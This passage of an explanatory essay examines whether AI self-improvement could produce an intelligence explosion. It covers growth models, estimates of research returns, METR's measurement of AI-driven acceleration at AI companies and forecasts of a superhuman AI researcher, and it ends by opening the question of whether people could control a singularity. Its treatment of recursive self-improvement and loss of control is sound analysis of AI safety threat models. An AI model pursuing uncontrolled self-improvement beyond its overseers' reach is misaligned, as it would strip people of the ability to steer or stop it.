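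At the crossover, the system starts contributing effort equal to its own intelligence. Total effort is then c + I, and the formula becomes dI/dt = (c + I) × I. Rising intelligence now increases the ratio's numerator and decreases its denominator, so the curve reaches infinity at month 18.

The dramatic growth comes almost entirely from falling recalcitrance. The table uses Bostrom's assumptions about effort and the same starting speed for every system, but varies how recalcitrance changes after the crossover.

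| Intelligence, compared with crossover | Recalcitrance falls as 1/I (Bostrom) | Recalcitrance stays constant | Recalcitrance rises in proportion to I |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 7.5 months | 10.5 months | 15 months |
| 4 times | 12 months | 2 years | 4.5 years |
| 10 times | 15.5 months | 3.7 years | 16 years |
| 100 times | 17.7 months | 8.5 years | 206 years |
| 1,000 times | just under 18 months | 13 years | about 2,100 years |

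All three systems improve themselves, and each puts in more effort as it gets smarter. With constant recalcitrance, the first doubling takes 10.5 months instead of 18, but later doublings slow down until they take 18 months again. With rising recalcitrance, the first doubling is slightly faster than before the crossover, and the second takes more than three years.

Bostrom thought that an AI would probably go from human level to superintelligence within minutes to years, though he didn't present the 18-month curve as a forecast. He gave several reasons to expect that such an AI would be easy to improve. A machine that had just learned to read with understanding could absorb a whole library within weeks, its owners could buy it more hardware, and a single missing insight might turn a mediocre system into a brilliant one.

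Thorstad finds it plausible that the library and the hardware could improve AI, but not that they could improve it enough to produce superintelligence. He thinks that appealing to the missing insight only restates the hope that an intelligence explosion will happen.

A commenter on the reading group's guide asked why a machine that could read so fast would not already have read most of the internet on its way to human level. The objection has held up well, because developers trained language models on much of the internet's text while the models were still far worse than people at most intellectual work. A human-level successor therefore won't have that text left to read. The models also already run on huge numbers of chips.

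Bostrom supported falling recalcitrance mainly by claiming that 18-month doublings roughly matched the history of hardware and software. Thorstad objects that doubling computing power is not the same as doubling intelligence, and that chip companies did not achieve their doublings with constant effort.

### When ideas get harder to find

Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond that nobody restocks, where the easiest fish are caught first and each later catch takes longer. For every billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research spending, US regulators approved more than 40 new drugs in the 1950s and fewer than one in the 2000s. Rich countries raised their spending on agricultural research by over 60 percent between 1971 and 1991, yet growth in crop yields fell by 15 percent.

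Thorstad's most relevant example is computer chips. The economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues found that research productivity in the semiconductor industry fell eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014. Moore's law continued only because companies put vastly more labour and money into research. Thorstad adds that replacing human researchers with machines would not solve this, because the difficulty comes from the problem itself, not from who works on it.

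The problem would remain hard, but machines could increase the effort that goes into it. Growth can be hyperbolic even with diminishing returns if research effort rises faster than difficulty. This is easy to check with a 1985 argument by the AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff, which Chalmers calls the speed explosion.

Suppose that chip speed doubles after every two years of researchers' work, and that AI systems running on those chips take over the research. After the first doubling they work twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on. These times add up to four years, by which time speed has passed every finite level.

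Bloom's figures show how much this would slow down if ideas became harder to find. Chips doubled about 21 times between 1971 and 2014, so an eighteenfold rise in effort means that each doubling took about 14 percent more work than the last. At that rate, the steps last 2 years, then about 14 months, then 8 months, and so on, for a total of four years and eight months. This delays the explosion by only eight months. It would be prevented only if each doubling took at least twice as much work as the one before.

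The same arithmetic weakens Thorstad's objection to Bostrom. Both define recalcitrance as the effort per unit of improvement. The effort needed to double the number of transistors rose eighteenfold, but a doubling in 2014 added millions of times as many transistors as one in 1971. The effort per added transistor therefore fell steeply, not quite as fast as Bostrom assumed but fast enough for his formula to give hyperbolic growth.

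Bloom's evidence shows that ideas for improving chips became harder to find, but not that they became hard enough to find to stop a feedback loop. Thorstad's other complaint, that transistors are not intelligence, is a much stronger objection to Bostrom's argument. The speed explosion also assumes that machines do all the work and that nothing else slows them down. Returns to research on AI software may differ from returns to research on chips, and only direct measurements can show by how much.

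### The complexity brake

In a 2011 article in *MIT Technology Review*, Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, and the computer scientist Mark Greaves gave a more specific reason to expect slow progress. They accepted that hardware was improving exponentially but argued that human-level AI also required new software. According to AI Impacts' summary, *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near*, they saw three ways to get this software: understand the brain scientifically, duplicate a brain, or build something equivalent from scratch.

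The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress* (2011) quotes writers who doubted that scientists would understand the brain by 2045 because of what they called the complexity brake. They argued that the brain gets harder to understand as researchers learn more, because closer study reveals more variation between neurons.

Kurzweil replied in the same magazine that the brain's design can't be as complicated as its finished structure. The human genome, which contains that design, compresses to only about 50 million bytes, so the brain must repeat simpler patterns many times. He also denied that software improves slowly. On one benchmark for planning problems, computers became 43 million times faster in fifteen years. Better hardware accounted for a factor of about 1,000 and better algorithms for a factor of about 43,000.

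The genome argument limits how long the recipe can be, but a short recipe can take a very long time to find. The benchmark is good evidence that algorithms sometimes improve faster than chips, but it covers only one well-studied type of problem and has no obvious connection to understanding brains.

Both sides expected neuroscience to matter more than it has. Today's language models are closest to Allen's third route, because developers built them from scratch by training artificial neural networks on data, without first working out how the brain's circuits produce thought.

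The brake could still apply to self-improvement if a machine had to understand itself before it could build something better. The engineer Igor Aleksander argued against Chalmers that a designer would need complete self-knowledge to exceed human intelligence. Chalmers replied that machine learning and artificial evolution can produce abilities that their designers don't fully understand. Language models have since become a large-scale example. Allen and Greaves were probably right that minds are hard to understand, but this difficulty is a weaker obstacle than they supposed.

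### Bottlenecks and physical limits

Even very fast researchers have to wait for slow processes. Thorstad follows Aghion and colleagues in applying this bottleneck argument to algorithms as well as economies. If nine-tenths of an algorithm's running time can be cut without limit but the remaining tenth can't be cut at all, the whole algorithm becomes at most ten times faster.

This objection weakens the case for a speed explosion more than diminishing returns do. Suppose each new generation of chips doubles the machines' speed but takes a year to manufacture, whoever designed it. The machines then can't double their speed more than once a year, however quickly they think, so growth would be exponential at most, not hyperbolic. According to *Superintelligence 6*, Kevin Kelly also thinks faster thought would soon be held up by slower processes.

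The guide also shows that the feedback is weak when a technology does only a small part of the work. Suppose Google makes its search engine 10 percent faster, and its employees spend about 0.5 percent of their working time searching. This saves 0.05 percent of their working time, which hardly speeds up Google's next improvement. If the company's products did most of its employees' work, the same 10 percent gain would make the employees nearly 10 percent more productive. Bostrom's crossover therefore depends on AI doing most of the research process, not just excelling at one part of it.

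But a bottleneck may not be permanent. Better software might make a slow step unnecessary or let researchers learn more from each experiment, and some software improvements need no new factories. Even if research stopped accelerating after becoming ten times faster, a decade's work would still take only a year.

Physical limits raise a similar issue. Thorstad notes that the smallest transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom, that densely packed circuits overheat, and that new chip plants cost billions of dollars. He infers that any route to better AI will eventually meet such limits. Chalmers agrees that limits exist but sees little reason to think human brains are close to them, because it would be surprising if evolution had recently stopped near the maximum. His point is persuasive, but it doesn't settle how fast machines could improve. Physics rules out infinite intelligence,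 which few people predict, and leaves plenty of room above the human level. The more useful question is how fast machines could advance beyond that level with the energy and chips available. *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity* proposes answering it by measuring real power use, data bandwidth and benchmark scores.

### Does more computing buy more intelligence?

Thorstad's last objection is that large increases in computing power produce only modest increases in performance. He relies on a 2022 survey by Thompson and colleagues, which covered chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and the modelling of underground oil reservoirs. In each field, computing power rose exponentially while performance rose only linearly.

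Thorstad also argues that if intelligence keeps pace with hardware, computers would have become about 33 million times more intelligent between 1972 and 2022, as the best chips went from 3,500 transistors to 114 billion. Anyone who accepts that figure has to explain what it means and why computers were still so limited after such a large gain.

That is a strong argument against treating transistor counts as a measure of intelligence. The evidence from games is weaker because it depends on the scale. Chess and Go use Elo ratings, on which a gain of 400 points multiplies a player's odds against the same opponent by ten. The same improvement can therefore be linear in rating and exponential in odds, and neither is the true rate at which intelligence grew.

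Steady improvement can also lead to abrupt changes in what a system is useful for. If many valuable problems are about equally hard, a steadily improving system will solve almost none of them for years and then many at once. The surge of solved problems in mathematics in 2026 is at least consistent with that pattern.

Thorstad's evidence predates this surge. The journal accepted his paper in March 2024, the performance survey is from 2022, and Bloom's chip data end in 2014. Thorstad invited defenders of the singularity to propose measures of intelligence that consistently grow exponentially, and wrote that nobody had yet given a plausible one. In 2025 the research group METR published a candidate. It measured how long skilled people need for the software tasks that AI systems complete in about half of their attempts, and found that this time had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019.

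Task length is a better guide to self-improvement than chess ratings, because AI research consists partly of long software tasks. It still isn't a general measure of intelligence, and the trend came from exponential growth in spending and computing power as well as better ideas. Results from newer systems therefore provide a measure, as Thorstad requested, but his main question remains open: whether progress would continue at that pace once machines had to supply the improvements themselves.

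### An extreme explosion or a shorter burst

Thorstad puts the burden of proof on anyone who predicts an intelligence explosion, because he thinks sustained hyperbolic growth in intelligence is improbable before anyone looks at the specific evidence. That burden seems fair for the hypothesis he attacks, in which machines come to exceed people in intelligence by as much as people exceed mice. Neither Chalmers's example of Turing nor Bostrom's list of possible improvements meets it.

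But showing that a claim lacks support does not show that it is false. Thorstad called the growth assumptions "implausible" in the abstract of his 2022 working paper, but "undersupported" in the published version. The later word fits his evidence better. He also writes in the published version that it should be uncontroversial that the hypothesis is false, which is a stronger claim than his arguments support.

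In *Rebooting the Singularity* (2025), Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini and Tom Davidson reply to Thorstad and other recent critics by separating a weak version of the singularity hypothesis from a strong one. They argue that the weak version is nearly as worrying for AI safety and much easier to defend. They also defend the strong version, using evidence about progress in machine learning and a mathematical model of when rapid growth would occur.

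Their first reply is more convincing. Thorstad accepts that diminishing returns may not seriously threaten research that goes only "a hop, skip or a jump" beyond current knowledge, and a short burst would need that kind of research. Such a burst doesn't require proportionate gains through dozens of generations, and it could happen even if a bottleneck limited the total speed-up to tenfold.

Other contributors have reached a similar middle position. According to the abstract of the talk *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?*, the most extreme scenarios are highly improbable, but self-improvement could credibly change AI capabilities within a short time in ways that matter for safety. Roman Yampolskiy (2017) notes in *The Singularity May Be Near* that even Walsh, whose objections are about runaway growth, doesn't argue that AI will fail to surpass human intelligence. Yampolskiy reviewed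 all six of Walsh's arguments and came to similar conclusions, though he thought a singularity was more likely than Walsh did.

The case for an extreme explosion, in which intelligence rises a hundredfold or more within months, remains weak. It requires recalcitrance (the difficulty of making further improvements) to keep falling, or effort to keep growing faster than recalcitrance, across a very wide range, and nobody has shown that either would happen. The case for a shorter burst is much stronger. It requires only that AI systems take over most of the work of AI research while useful improvements remain within reach. But a burst isn't assured, because a large increase in machine labour might add little to research.

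The draft that Kirk-Giannini posted on the Effective Altruism Forum assumed that the number of AI researchers, and hence the effort they supply, grows in proportion to computing power. A critic objected that running two copies of the same system is not like hiring two people, because two people bring different ideas and training. Kirk-Giannini asked readers to imagine copying a talented engineer called Ava. He argued that her copies could retrain and develop new ideas, whereas a company that keeps hiring engineers eventually runs out of good ones. The critic agreed that a few copies of Ava would be useful, but expected a company staffed entirely by copies to have all her blind spots.

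Both effects are plausible, and they matter more as the number of copies grows. A laboratory that could run ten thousand copies might get as much done as ten thousand researchers would, or only as much as a few hundred who keep making the same mistakes. If the second is closer to the truth, even a fully automated laboratory might speed up only modestly.

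## How strong would the feedback from AI to AI research have to be?

Research in a laboratory staffed by AI systems would keep speeding up only if each improvement sped up later research more than using up the easy ideas slowed it down. Growth models include a precise form of this condition, and evidence from inside AI companies is starting to show whether it holds.

### Three kinds of growth in one equation

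Let A stand for the capability of AI systems on some numerical scale, and Ȧ for the amount by which A grows each year. Many models of self-improvement assume that

Ȧ = kA^r

Here k is a constant that sets the overall pace, and r measures how strongly capability feeds back into progress. When r is below 1, the percentage growth rate falls as A rises. When r is exactly 1, it stays constant and growth is exponential. When r is above 1, it rises, growth is hyperbolic and the curve reaches infinity at a finite date.

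Solving the equation shows that each doubling of A takes 2^(1−r) times as long as the one before. In the table, the first doubling always takes a year.

| r | Each doubling, compared with the last | Time for ten doublings (about a thousandfold) | Time to infinity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 41% longer | 75 years | never |
| 0.9 | 7% longer | 14 years | never |
| 1 | the same | 10 years | never |
| 1.1 | 7% shorter | 7.5 years | 15 years |
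| 1.5 | 29% shorter | 3.3 years | 3.4 years |
| 2 | half as long | just under 2 years | 2 years |

Systems on either side of r = 1 can look alike for years. Lowering r from 1.1 to 0.9 increases the time to a thousandfold gain from 7.5 years to 14, which is a smaller increase than halving k would cause.

### AI systems as the researchers

In 1995 the economist Charles Jones published a growth model in which ideas get harder to find. The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, shows how researchers have applied it to AI. Jones's central equation is

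Ȧ = δL^λ A^(1−β)

In this equation, A is the level of technology, L is the number of researchers and δ is the productivity of each one. The exponent λ, which is at most 1, accounts for researchers duplicating each other's work. If λ is 0.6, twice as many researchers make progress only about 1.5 times as fast. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 0.5, each doubling of technology cuts the growth rate the same researchers can achieve by about 29 percent. Growth therefore slows if the number of researchers stays constant. Jones thought technology had kept growing exponentially because the population had grown too.

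For AI, let A be efficiency, the amount of research work that AI systems do with each unit of computing power, and let C be the computing power that runs them. If AI systems do all the research, the workforce is L = CA. Putting this into Jones's equation gives

Ȧ = δ(CA)^λ A^(1−β) = δC^λ A^(1+λ−β)

If C stays constant, this is the same as Ȧ = kA^r, with r = 1 + λ − β. Growth is explosive only if λ exceeds β. Doubling efficiency doubles the AI workforce, which multiplies the growth rate by 2^λ, but the remaining ideas are harder to find, which divides it by 2^β. If λ is 0.6 and β is 0.5, the growth rate rises by about 7 percent each time efficiency doubles. If β is 0.7 instead, it falls by about 7 percent.

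Ord points out that this model describes a labour explosion, because the AI systems become cheaper to run and more numerous but no cleverer. He regards it as a lower bound, since the AI systems could also work on making their successors more intelligent.

The letter r causes confusion in this literature. Ord uses it for the exponent 1 + λ − β, while Tom Davidson and several others use it for the ratio λ/β. The mix-up is easy to miss because both numbers pass 1 at the same point. But they can differ elsewhere. For example, λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5 give an exponent of 1.1 and a ratio of 1.2. Below, r always means the exponent, and λ/β is called the returns ratio.

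The returns ratio is roughly the number of times efficiency doubles for each doubling of research effort. For the computer chips that Bloom studied, efficiency doubled 21 times while research effort doubled a little over four times, so the ratio was about 5, far above the threshold.

### Solomonoff's four years

In Ray Solomonoff's speed explosion, ideas never get harder to find and researchers never duplicate work, so β is 0, λ is 1 and r is 2. Each doubling of computer speed takes half as long as the last, and the total is

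2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 4 years

The tenth doubling takes about 34 hours and the twentieth takes two minutes.

According to Ord, the roboticist Hans Moravec later found that even slower progress would produce a singularity. The times taken by successive generations of machines still add up to a finite total if the nth generation is n² times as fast as the first, but not if it is only n times as fast.

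In those two minutes, however, the machines would have to design, manufacture and install a new generation of chips, and faster thinking can't shorten all of that work.

### Why the length of each cycle matters

Ord generalises this difficulty. Equations such as Ȧ = kA^r treat improvement as continuous, but AI systems improve in cycles, in which developers build a system and then use it to help build the next one. Ord calls the length of a cycle the generation time. He proves that capability reaches infinity at a finite date if, and only if, two conditions hold:

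1. The generation times add up to a finite total, so that infinitely many cycles fit into a finite period.
2. The gains from all the cycles add up to more than any finite amount.

A finite number of cycles, each with a finite gain, leaves capability finite, so a singularity requires infinitely many cycles before some date. If infinitely many cycles occur before that date and their combined gains have no limit, capability passes every level before then.

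A laboratory whose cycles never get shorter than some minimum can't meet the first condition, however large its gains. Suppose each cycle takes six months and adds A² to capability A. Starting from 1, capability goes to 2, 6, 42 and 1,806, and passes three million after two and a half years. That is much faster than exponential growth, but capability is still finite on every date. In the continuous equation with the same feedback, capability becomes infinite at the end of the first six months.

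In the simple equation Ȧ = kA^r, all growth faster than exponential ends in a singularity. Once improvement cycles take time, faster-than-exponential growth usually doesn't produce a singularity. Kurzweil had also preferred growth of this kind. Ord notes that in 2003 Kurzweil proposed Ȧ = kA log(A), which never reaches infinity, because he could not see how a finite world could produce infinite knowledge.

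The theorem is sound, and a minimum generation time seems almost certain. Ord estimates that an improvement cycle takes seconds for the software wrapped around a model, months for a better training process and decades for a new way of printing chips. The quick cycles affect only a small part of what makes an AI system good at research, so he expects them to run out of improvements unless the slow ones also advance.

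But the absence of a singularity is little evidence of safety, as two of Ord's own examples show. In one, the nth cycle takes 1/n years and multiplies A by 2^A. There is no singularity, because the total time, 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, grows without limit. But if A starts at 1, it has more than 600 digits after four cycles, which take just over two years. In the other example, the nth cycle takes 1/n^1.01 years and adds only 1/n to A. This leads to a singularity after about a century, but in the first 13 years A gains only about 14 units.

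Ord expects a more moderate course. Progress would begin at the exponential pace of human research and speed up as AI shortened the research cycles. Once the cycles could not get any shorter, progress would continue at a faster exponential pace and finally level off. He warns that even a fixed tenfold speed-up could be dangerous.

His analysis also implies limits on what measurements can show. Monthly growth that rose from 10 percent to 20 and then 30 would not prove that a singularity was coming, because the outcome depends on what happens after the measurements stop. Some measures could also reach infinity harmlessly. METR's measure, the length of task an AI system can complete, would become infinite if a system stopped making mistakes on that kind of task, even if it remained poor at other things.

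### Estimates of the returns to software research

Whether progress accelerates still depends on λ/β. Researchers can estimate this ratio from history by dividing the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of research effort, provided both rates have been fairly steady. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), Karthik Tadepalli compares his own estimate with those of Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson; Davidson and Tom Houlden; Ege Erdil and colleagues; and Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, writing for Epoch AI.

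| Estimate | Evidence | Returns ratio λ/β | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eth and Davidson, 2025 | Several fields | | 1 to 4 |
| Davidson and Houlden, 2025 | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 |
| Erdil and colleagues, 2024 | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 |
| Ho and Whitfill, 2025 | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |
| Ho and Whitfill, 2025 | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |
| Tadepalli, 2026 | Mainly language models | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 |

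Most of the central estimates are a little above the threshold of 1, but only Ho and Whitfill's range for language models lies entirely above it.

Tadepalli's figure shows why the uncertainty is so large. He estimates that AI efficiency grows about 2.5-fold a year and research staff about 2.4-fold, which gives a returns ratio just above 1. But his efficiency estimate pools four measurements that differ by a factor of more than ten. In one, the cost of reaching a fixed score on graduate-level science questions, after allowing for better hardware, has fallen about 3.2-fold a year. In another, the computing power needed to train a language model to a fixed standard halved every 8.4 months between 2012 and 2023, and a similar measure for computer vision halved every nine months. Taken separately, these three imply returns ratios between about 1.1 and 1.4.

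The remaining measurement, from a study by Hans Gundlach and colleagues, implies a ratio of about 0.1. They retrained older types of AI model with and without particular innovations, and attributed almost all the efficiency gained since 2012 to changes that help more as models get larger. They attributed only a 2.6-fold gain over eleven years to changes that help equally at every size. If that is right, efficiency might improve much more slowly in a laboratory whose computing power had stopped growing, which is the situation these models describe.

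How research effort is measured also matters. AI companies were acquiring more chips for experiments while they hired staff, so any progress that came from the extra chips makes the returns to labour look higher than they are.

### Can labour replace computing power?

AI research needs chips to run experiments as well as to run the AI researchers. If experiments are essential, adding millions of AI researchers without adding chips would eventually achieve very little.

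Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated how easily labour can replace research computing power. They used data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, with 27 observations in all. Their measure is the elasticity of substitution, σ, which Nordhaus used for labour and machines in the whole economy. In the notation used here, with γ as the weight of computing power in research, their conditions for explosive growth are:

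| Labour and computing power | σ | Explosive growth requires |
|---|---|---|
| Replace each other easily | Above 1 | λ greater than β |
| Intermediate case | Exactly 1 | λ(1 − γ) greater than β |
| Mostly need each other | Below 1 | β below 0 |

If β were below 0, ideas would get easier to find as technology advanced, and even a constant human workforce could set off an explosion. Whitfill and Wu find that fairly implausible, so in their model a σ below 1 practically rules out an explosion.

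Whitfill and Wu got two opposite answers. As computing became cheaper relative to wages, companies used much more of it per employee, and a simple model of this shift gives a σ of 2.58. But the largest models also grew, so an experiment near the frontier became more expensive. When Whitfill and Wu counted experiments of that size instead of raw computing power, they got a σ of −0.10. σ cannot be negative in the model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

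Neither estimate deserves much confidence, because Whitfill and Wu had no direct data on research computing. They assumed that every company in every year used a third as much computing for research as for training, a ratio that one news outlet had reported for OpenAI in 2024. This assumption makes the number of frontier-scale experiments constant, and they acknowledge that it could make the second estimate badly wrong.

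Even a σ below 1 could allow a large temporary speed-up. If labour and computing power start out equally important, unlimited AI labour could at most double effective research effort when σ is 0.5, and raise it at most sixteenfold when σ is 0.8. Both values rule out an endless explosion in Whitfill and Wu's model, but a sixteenfold increase could still transform AI within a few years.

### Cheaper researchers and more capable ones

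Another objection, from Tadepalli, is that the standard model assumes enough weak researchers can match any strong one. It implies that some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli's own model therefore separates efficiency from capability, which he defines as the share of research tasks that AI can do at all.

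An explosion then requires both efficiency and capability to improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, AI systems need less and less compute for their own tasks, but research still has to wait for people to do the rest. Improving capability alone lets AI systems take over more tasks, but a fixed supply of chips has to cover all of them, and the AI workforce doesn't grow.

Tadepalli measures capability by the length of software task that leading AI systems can complete. In METR's data, this length has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. He infers from the spread of lengths among METR's tasks that each doubling lets AI take over about 60 percent of the work that still needs people. He attributes just under half of the trend to better software and the rest to more computing power. On these figures, capability improves more than three times as fast as an explosion requires, while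 efficiency improves barely fast enough.

He then ran 200,000 simulations with inputs drawn from the published ranges. Both conditions held in 49 percent of them. In another 37 percent only capability improved fast enough, and in 7 percent only efficiency did. Knowing the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45 percent of the uncertainty about the outcome, more than knowing everything else in the model.

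The 49 percent figure reflects the ranges Tadepalli chose, and he says it is not the probability of an explosion. His model leaves out the chips that experiments need, and including them would lower the figure if Whitfill and Wu's pessimistic estimate is right. It also leaves out AI systems that choose research directions better than any person, which could raise the figure. Because his equations are continuous, they reach infinity whenever both conditions hold. By Ord's theorem, real research, which proceeds in cycles, would keep accelerating without reaching infinity.

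### Has AI already sped up AI research?

El Louadi (2025) argued in *Humanity in the Age of AI* that Good's intelligence explosion had no empirical support. He wrote that experiments in self-improvement had produced gains for a cycle or two and then levelled off, and that people had invented every major new design. He also argued that returns were diminishing, since annual spending on AI research rose from $52 billion in 2020 to a projected $250 billion in 2025, while yearly gains on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6.

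The argument from MMLU is weak because scores can't exceed 100 percent, so gains have to shrink as models approach that limit. The Epoch Capabilities Index avoids much of this problem by merging many benchmarks into one scale. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score began rising 90 percent faster in April 2024. El Louadi was therefore wrong to write that progress showed no acceleration. But this acceleration roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, so it doesn't show that AI was improving itself.

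His narrower claim, that no system had kept improving itself without people, remains true. Anthropic writes in *When AI builds itself* that it is delegating a growing share of AI development to AI, but that no system can yet design its own successor. The company has also sorted its model development into 378 kinds of task, weighted them by staff time and rated how far AI has automated each. It published only the overall shares, as Tadepalli notes, so outsiders can't check which tasks AI has taken over.

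The share of tasks that AI does also does not measure how much it speeds up research, because the work left to people can hold up the rest. Employees' estimates of how much AI helps them are weak evidence too. In a May 2026 review of an Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) criticised the company's survey for its small sample and its framing, and noted that people find such questions hard to answer accurately.

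The best evidence so far comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff spent eleven weeks examining the company's internal data and interviewed about fifteen employees. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. A METR chart reproduced in 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026) shows the yearly gain rising from about 15 points to about 29.

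The estimated speed-up depends on the method. Other reasonable ways of analysing the benchmarks give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its acceleration, or that other companies tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

The cause is harder to establish than the speed-up. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 percent of it by October 2026, though other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. Epoch's index had sped up by a similar factor in 2024 without much help from AI systems doing research, so a speed-up alone does not show that AI caused it. Anthropic redacted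 most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders must rely on METR's judgement.

Anthropic itself had been more cautious. In the public version of an August report, it said that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), METR calculated from the private version that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

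METR also found that the speed-up came mainly from AI helping human researchers. As Globaia reports, AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training by itself. METR therefore measured feedback in which people use AI assistants to build slightly better ones, whereas the equation for Ȧ assumes that AI does all the research. Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026) add in *What Improves, Who Drives It* that a series of better AI agents doesn't show that the process of improving them has improved.

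### Google DeepMind and the public index

According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026), Google DeepMind, by contrast, reported in October that it had seen no significant speed-up in its own research, although AI wrote most of its production code. Its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and people still had to steer or contribute to about 88 percent of code changes. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, and the company credited this to more computing power and organisational investment.

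On 29 November The News International reported that Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior executive at the laboratory, had called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains. His claim is hard to reconcile with the October report, which at least rests on a measured trend, unless AI's contribution grew quickly that autumn or he was using the term loosely.

DeepMind's experience also shows that writing more code doesn't guarantee faster research. Thomas Kwa of METR has tried to infer research speed from the growth in Anthropic's code output, though not all his colleagues agree with him. If other work takes half of researchers' time and has to keep pace with the code, even instant coding can at most double the amount of code they produce. A bigger increase would suggest that the other work isn't such a strict bottleneck. A reader replied that easier coding may let people test more ideas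 without finding good ones more often.

The public Epoch index shows some acceleration in 2026. Epoch AI reported in September that the best score had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 154 in November 2025, and *The Epoch Brief* (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a record 174 a year later. If the scale has stayed the same, that is a gain of 20 points, or about 1.4 times the trend, which matches METR's estimate for all companies. But Epoch's uncertainty about the Gemini score alone means the gain could be from 16 to 22 points, so this comparison is only weak support.

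### The AI Futures Project's dates

METR's assessment led the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, to bring its predictions forward sharply. The group is best known for *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025 in which AI automates AI research during 2027. Its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) estimates that AI is now progressing 1.7 times as fast as its historical rate. METR's figures imply about the same, since 80 percent of a 90 percent speed-up is 72 percent. The group's estimate puts the speed-up from AI five months ahead of the scenario.

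All the forecasters now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down. By this they mean AI so good that a company would rather lose all its human researchers than give it up, even if those people were the best in the world. They also give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will be able to do all white-collar work before 2028. Their methods give these dates for the superhuman researcher:

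| Method | Date |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent trend in AI's research judgement | July or September 2027 |
| Extend employees' estimates of how much AI helps | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on automated tasks | Late 2027 |
| Extend AI's help to researchers per point on the Epoch index | July or December 2027 |
| Run the group's full model, keeping only results that match a 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |

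The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because several of the methods extend short series from the same company and employees' estimates have the weaknesses that METR described. The earliest date comes from a model that had just predicted poorly. Less than three months before, even its most aggressive version gave less than a 4 percent chance of a 1.7-fold speed-up by November. Lifland and colleagues could not firmly explain the error, so the February date relies on the few simulations that happened to match.

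The group's earlier check of its scenario, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026), also found that measured progress was slower than predicted, at about 65 percent of the forecast pace in 2025. The group later raised that figure to about 75 percent. AI capabilities can be behind the scenario while AI's contribution to research is ahead of it, but the date when a superhuman researcher arrives depends on both.

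Lifland and colleagues also tried adding a second measurement to the full model, a speed-up of only 1.2 in May 2026. This made the predicted dates later, because it implied slower growth than in most of the simulations that reached 1.7 by November. A rise from 1.2 to 1.7 in six months is fast, but two measurements aren't enough to tell whether the speed-up will keep growing or settle at 2 or 3. Companies were also adding chips during those months, so the rise isn't enough to establish whether λ exceeds β, which determines what would happen if the supply of computing power stayed constant.

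## Could people control a singularity?

Controlling a singularity can mean slowing, steering or stopping the process that leads to superintelligent machines, or directing the machines once they exist. A government might halt AI research without knowing how to make a machine obey, and a company with a perfectly obedient machine might still be unable to stop a rival from building a dangerous one.

### Is the process out of anyone's hands?

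*Futuristic Scenarios and Human Nature* contrasts technological determinism, the view that technology is an autonomous force driving social change, with voluntarism, the view that its use depends on human choices. Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns is close to pure determinism, since its equations leave out human decisions. Kurzweil has pointed out that computing kept getting cheaper through the Depression and two world wars, but nobody was trying to stop that trend then, and wartime governments paid for some of the first electronic computers. Its survival is therefore little guide to what would happen if governments tried to end it.

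Vinge argued that competition, rather than a law of history, would make the singularity inevitable if it is possible. Every advance in automation brings such an economic, military or even artistic advantage, he wrote, that forbidding it only ensures that someone else gets it first. He thought this would hold even if every government understood the threat and was in "deadly fear" of it. He believed people could still influence the outcome because they would start the process and could choose its initial conditions, though he admitted that the right choice may not be obvious.

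Lanier denies that technology creates itself. In *You Are Not a Gadget* (2010), he compares belief in the singularity to belief in the Rapture, when some American evangelicals expect God to call the faithful to heaven. People who expect the Rapture soon may not bother to fix the problems of this life, and engineers who expect the singularity soon may likewise stop designing technology to serve people and prepare for it instead. In a conversation published by the website Edge, Lanier adds that talk of helping "the AI" hides people, including the translators whose work supplies its data and the owners of the computers, who collect the profits.

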